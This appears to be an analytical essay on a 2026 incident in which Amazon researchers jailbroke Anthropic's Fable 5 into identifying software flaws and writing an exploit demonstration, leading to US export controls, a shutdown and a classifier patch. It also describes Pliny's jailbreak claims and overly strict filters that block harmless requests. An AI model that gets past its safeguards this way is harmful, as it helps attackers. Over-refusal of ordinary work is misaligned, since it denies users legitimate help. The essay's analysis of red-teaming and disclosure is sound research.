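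Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Professional red-teamers hadn't found one for long hacking tasks, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests. However, 0DIN had 11 jailbreaks of its own that worked on the first day.

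CyberScoop reported a total of 1,000 hours of internal and external testing, but the launch announcement uses that figure for the bounty alone. Anthropic later put the total at thousands of hours, including work by its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private firms. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a rate as high as one per 330 hours of work. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that its staff could catch them.

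Within two days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had talked the model out of its trained refusals but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

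The jailbreak that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

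Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that officials telephoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The National Security Agency, which had been working with Mythos, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

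Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend. An official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the government ran its own tests, and that the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI standards center, rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. On 26 June the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter that ended the controls. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them.

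### The case for pulling the model

Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous to give the public without strong protection. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and within days researchers had found a way around some of them. The warning about this came from a company with billions invested in Anthropic, so officials had little reason to suspect exaggeration. They couldn't know that Friday how much more the method could bypass, and they could reverse a shutdown after a few weeks, unlike a large cyberattack.

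David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

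Anthropic disputes this history. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to the company who said that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The Commerce Department did not explain the danger in its letter either, and no company can repair a flaw in 90 minutes if nobody will describe it. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so the company could have offered to pause Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated.

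The government's case is weakest on why the order included Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had the model with some of its hacking safeguards removed, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Officials may have included it for another reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this during discussions of the jailbreak.

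Some critics doubted that security was the only motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility toward the company. Sacks denied any connection. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

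### The case that it was a minor bypass

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It says that every company's safeguards have such jailbreaks and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. Public contests support the claim about safeguards. Attackers broke every model in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, for example.

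Anthropic's better argument came from tests it ran over the following two weeks. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. All eight models that Anthropic lists as tested on the exploit demonstration could also produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. An attacker could therefore have got these results from another model without jailbreaking Fable 5.

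Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the outcome, though Amazon and the government had the report and could have repeated them. More importantly, easy flaws are a poor test of what a jailbreak can unlock. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it saw as minor, already known and relatively simple. If every capable model can find them, the comparison shows only that Amazon's results were harmless. To learn whether the same method would have worked on the difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, someone would have to try it on a set of those. Anthropic stated that the technique didn't expose any ability to find such flaws, but the comparison it described doesn't include that test.

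The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because exploit development is on its list of things Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The company called Amazon's result a borderline case, within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That description fits the search for simple flaws better than it fits working exploit code. The classifiers arguably failed once to block something they were meant to block, although the failure would score zero on Anthropic's severity scale because other models could produce the same result.

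### The case that it was ordinary defensive work

Anthropic gave Amazon's paper in confidence to Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She wrote that Amazon's researchers had tested the models on open-source code with publicly cataloged flaws and on new code they had planted flaws in. The requests that worked were the kind that software maintainers make every day. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that there had been no bypass, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the behavior without making the model worse at repairing software.

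Anthropic said the help was harmless because other models offered it too. Moussouris went further, arguing that defenders needed this help from every model. Her argument would apply even if Fable 5 had been the only model that could provide it.

Moussouris had also been on the US team that spent years negotiating exemptions to similar rules. In 2013 an international export agreement had added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they covered reporting flaws and emergency work after an attack. She recalled that in the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so browsers came with weak ciphers that attackers could break.

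An attacker can make the same requests about someone else's software and learn where it is vulnerable. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders install repairs, and the small organizations Moussouris worries about are often slow. But her reading of the results Amazon reported is persuasive, because the flaws were either already public or planted for the test. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter supporting her view, but their support is weaker evidence than their number suggests because, by her account, they had not read the paper.

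Overall, the published evidence favors Anthropic and Moussouris on how dangerous the jailbreak was. The government had a better point about procedure. Anthropic had released a model it considered dangerous without any agreement on what finding would justify withdrawing it or who would decide, and the 90-minute ultimatum was a poor substitute for such an agreement.

### The repair and what it cost

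Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and in the few remaining cases, according to the company, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone would need 69 attempts for an even chance of one success, and would set off the classifier dozens of times. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 so its staff can find patterns like this.

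The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, without giving a figure. Even a small increase can affect many people, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers using the technique, and that the new classifier blocks 99 of those while wrongly flagging an extra 0.5% of the rest. It then also flags

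0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 harmless requests,

or about 50 for every attack it stops. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would be similar for any rare attack.

Users had found the safeguards too strict even before the repair. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the new false alarms burdened defenders, most of whom would never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expected other American companies to tighten their own filters so the government would not single them out.

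When the new classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user can therefore still get the same help. The repair makes Fable 5 safer only if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and the published comparison doesn't show whether it could.

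Anthropic and the government also changed how they would handle future jailbreak reports. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set up a team to monitor researchers' jailbreak reports around the clock. It also began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If these arrangements had existed in June, Amazon's finding could have gone to engineers at CAISI, and Jassy would have had less reason to raise it with the Treasury secretary.

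### Rijmen and Preneel's warning

Blocking 99% of attacks that use one technique is little evidence that a defence will block the next technique. In their 1994 paper on MacGuffin, Rijmen and Preneel warned against changing a design "with only existing attacks in mind". A designer could have rewired MacGuffin so that their four-round pattern no longer worked, but the S-boxes would still have given the same output for many different inputs, and Rijmen and Preneel could have used the same search program to look for the next-best pattern. New S-boxes chosen only to stop differential attacks might have weakened the cipher against linear cryptanalysis. Schneier's amateur client and SIKE's designers both learned that repairing a design against known attacks may help little.

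The warning applies less strongly to a classifier. Its developer trains it on examples, so it may learn to block variations of an attack that nobody has tried yet, whereas an altered cipher does not generalize in this way. The developer can also replace the classifier again a week later. A company that monitors its traffic and makes repairs quickly can therefore rely on a series of narrow patches for longer than a cipher's users could. This works only if the company learns of each new attack before it does much harm, and a patch cannot undo the release of answers an attacker has already received.

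Narrow patches can also make a product worse as they accumulate, because each one may block some harmless requests, and a company under political pressure has more reason to add patches than to remove them. Patches don't always make a model harder to break, either, as the research on training agents against prompt injection found.

Anthropic made a broader repair when it introduced the exchange classifier, which addressed the reason a whole family of attacks had worked. It is hard to tell from a success rate on the reported technique whether the June repair was as general. It would be more informative to train the classifier on some variations of the technique, test it on others kept out of training, and report both the result and the increase in false alarms.

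### Who could check the findings

Rijmen and Preneel's attack appeared in the same volume as MacGuffin, so any reader could check it against the cipher's tables. Publishing it put nobody at risk. Three later findings show how much this has changed.

| Finding | What became public | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| MacGuffin, December 1994 | The full attack, beside the design | Anyone with the proceedings |
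| Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris | People with access to Amazon's report |
| HAWK and seven-round AES, July 2026 | Both attacks | Anyone for HAWK; specialists for AES |
| Weaknesses in internet cryptography, December 2026 | That they exist, and what to do about them | The two companies and the US government |

Because Amazon's report stayed private, the public argument about it relied on competing summaries. Axios' sources said that at least five other companies had also called officials. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak and that the jailbreak unlocked nothing special. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the order was also secret until Bloomberg published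 it on 16 June. The public therefore had almost nothing to check these accounts against in the first days after the shutdown.

There are good reasons to keep a jailbreak secret, at least for a while. The MacGuffin attack was too demanding for any reader to use, but a working jailbreak may need only a text box, and a reader can copy it in seconds. Secrecy gives the company time to repair its classifiers, which may take only days or weeks. After the repair, the case for secrecy is weaker, though attackers could still use a published method to look for variations.

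If a jailbreak method stays secret permanently, other companies can't learn whether their own models have the same weakness, and researchers can't tell whether the attack is new or an old one with different wording. When someone announces a universal jailbreak but withholds the method, as happened in July 2026, outsiders can't distinguish a serious break from a few impressive screenshots. The claimant gets attention either way, and if the company dismisses the claim, outsiders can't check the dismissal.

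Someone can sometimes prove a break without revealing the method. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that full attacks like the one on HAWK are easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The attacker could instead keep the code private. Outsiders would create new keys and publish only the public half, and the attacker would send back signatures that only the owner of the secret half should be able to make. For a jailbreak, an independent grader could choose new forbidden questions and examine the answers privately. The grader would learn that the method works and how broadly, but not what it is.

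This doesn't work for attacks that require too much computation to run, like the one on seven-round AES. For those, the finder has to show the reasoning, and specialists have to read it. Green notes that a computer-checked proof can help, but someone still has to check that it proves the theorem that matters.

### The weaknesses of December 2026

In July, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and a reduced version of AES. But in December, it and OpenAI restricted access to their research on weaknesses in internet cryptography, which they had found while testing unreleased models, Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

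The difference is easy to defend because the December weaknesses, unlike the July attacks, affect systems in use. Replacing those systems will take far longer than retraining a classifier, and many organizations will need more time than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying to finish by mid-2027. If the companies published a working method today, attackers could use it until the slowest organization had replaced its systems.

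Users also don't need to know the method to protect themselves. NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, which the companies say does not share the weaknesses. A bank can therefore start replacing its older public-key systems without knowing which algorithm is affected or how anyone would attack it. This makes secrecy less harmful than it would be if a safe response depended on those details.

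But people deciding which systems to replace first would benefit from knowing which algorithms are weak, and the companies have not told them. Official statements were little help. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Owners of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who may spend it, could not tell from the companies' statement whether the problem affected them. Bitcoin's price rose after the statement but lost the gain the same afternoon.

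The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long they and the government knew before warning the public, or judge whether the process was quick. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The NSA protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it has reasons to want some weaknesses kept quiet. Outsiders can't tell whether that influenced the timing.

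Secrecy will protect users only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones. They also noted that labs outside the United States are doing this research. Secrecy helps mainly if defenders use the time to replace vulnerable systems. The companies could support that work by naming the affected algorithms now and setting a date for publishing the methods. Naming the algorithms would show rival researchers where to look, but serious attackers are presumably already examining the few public-key systems that most of the internet uses.

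### Pausing before release

Anthropic has since tried to deal with breaks before customers depend on the model. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In its June launch announcement, Anthropic had said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, even if the safeguards were too broad.

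A pause is much easier on users than a recall, because nobody loses a tool they have built their work around. It also gives Anthropic time for a broad repair, which it could hardly have attempted during the June shutdown, with the government waiting and customers locked out. But far fewer people can attack an unreleased model. Amazon found its jailbreak within days of the release, although invited testers had already worked on Fable 5 for thousands of hours. Defenders who could have used the new model also have to wait, while attackers can use whatever other companies release in the meantime.

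How much the pause achieves will depend on when Anthropic decides the filters are good enough. It could commit in advance to a standard that outsiders can check, such as 10,000 hours of skilled attack without a universal jailbreak, and to a limit on how many harmless requests the filters may block. Otherwise competition from other companies may determine when the pause ends.
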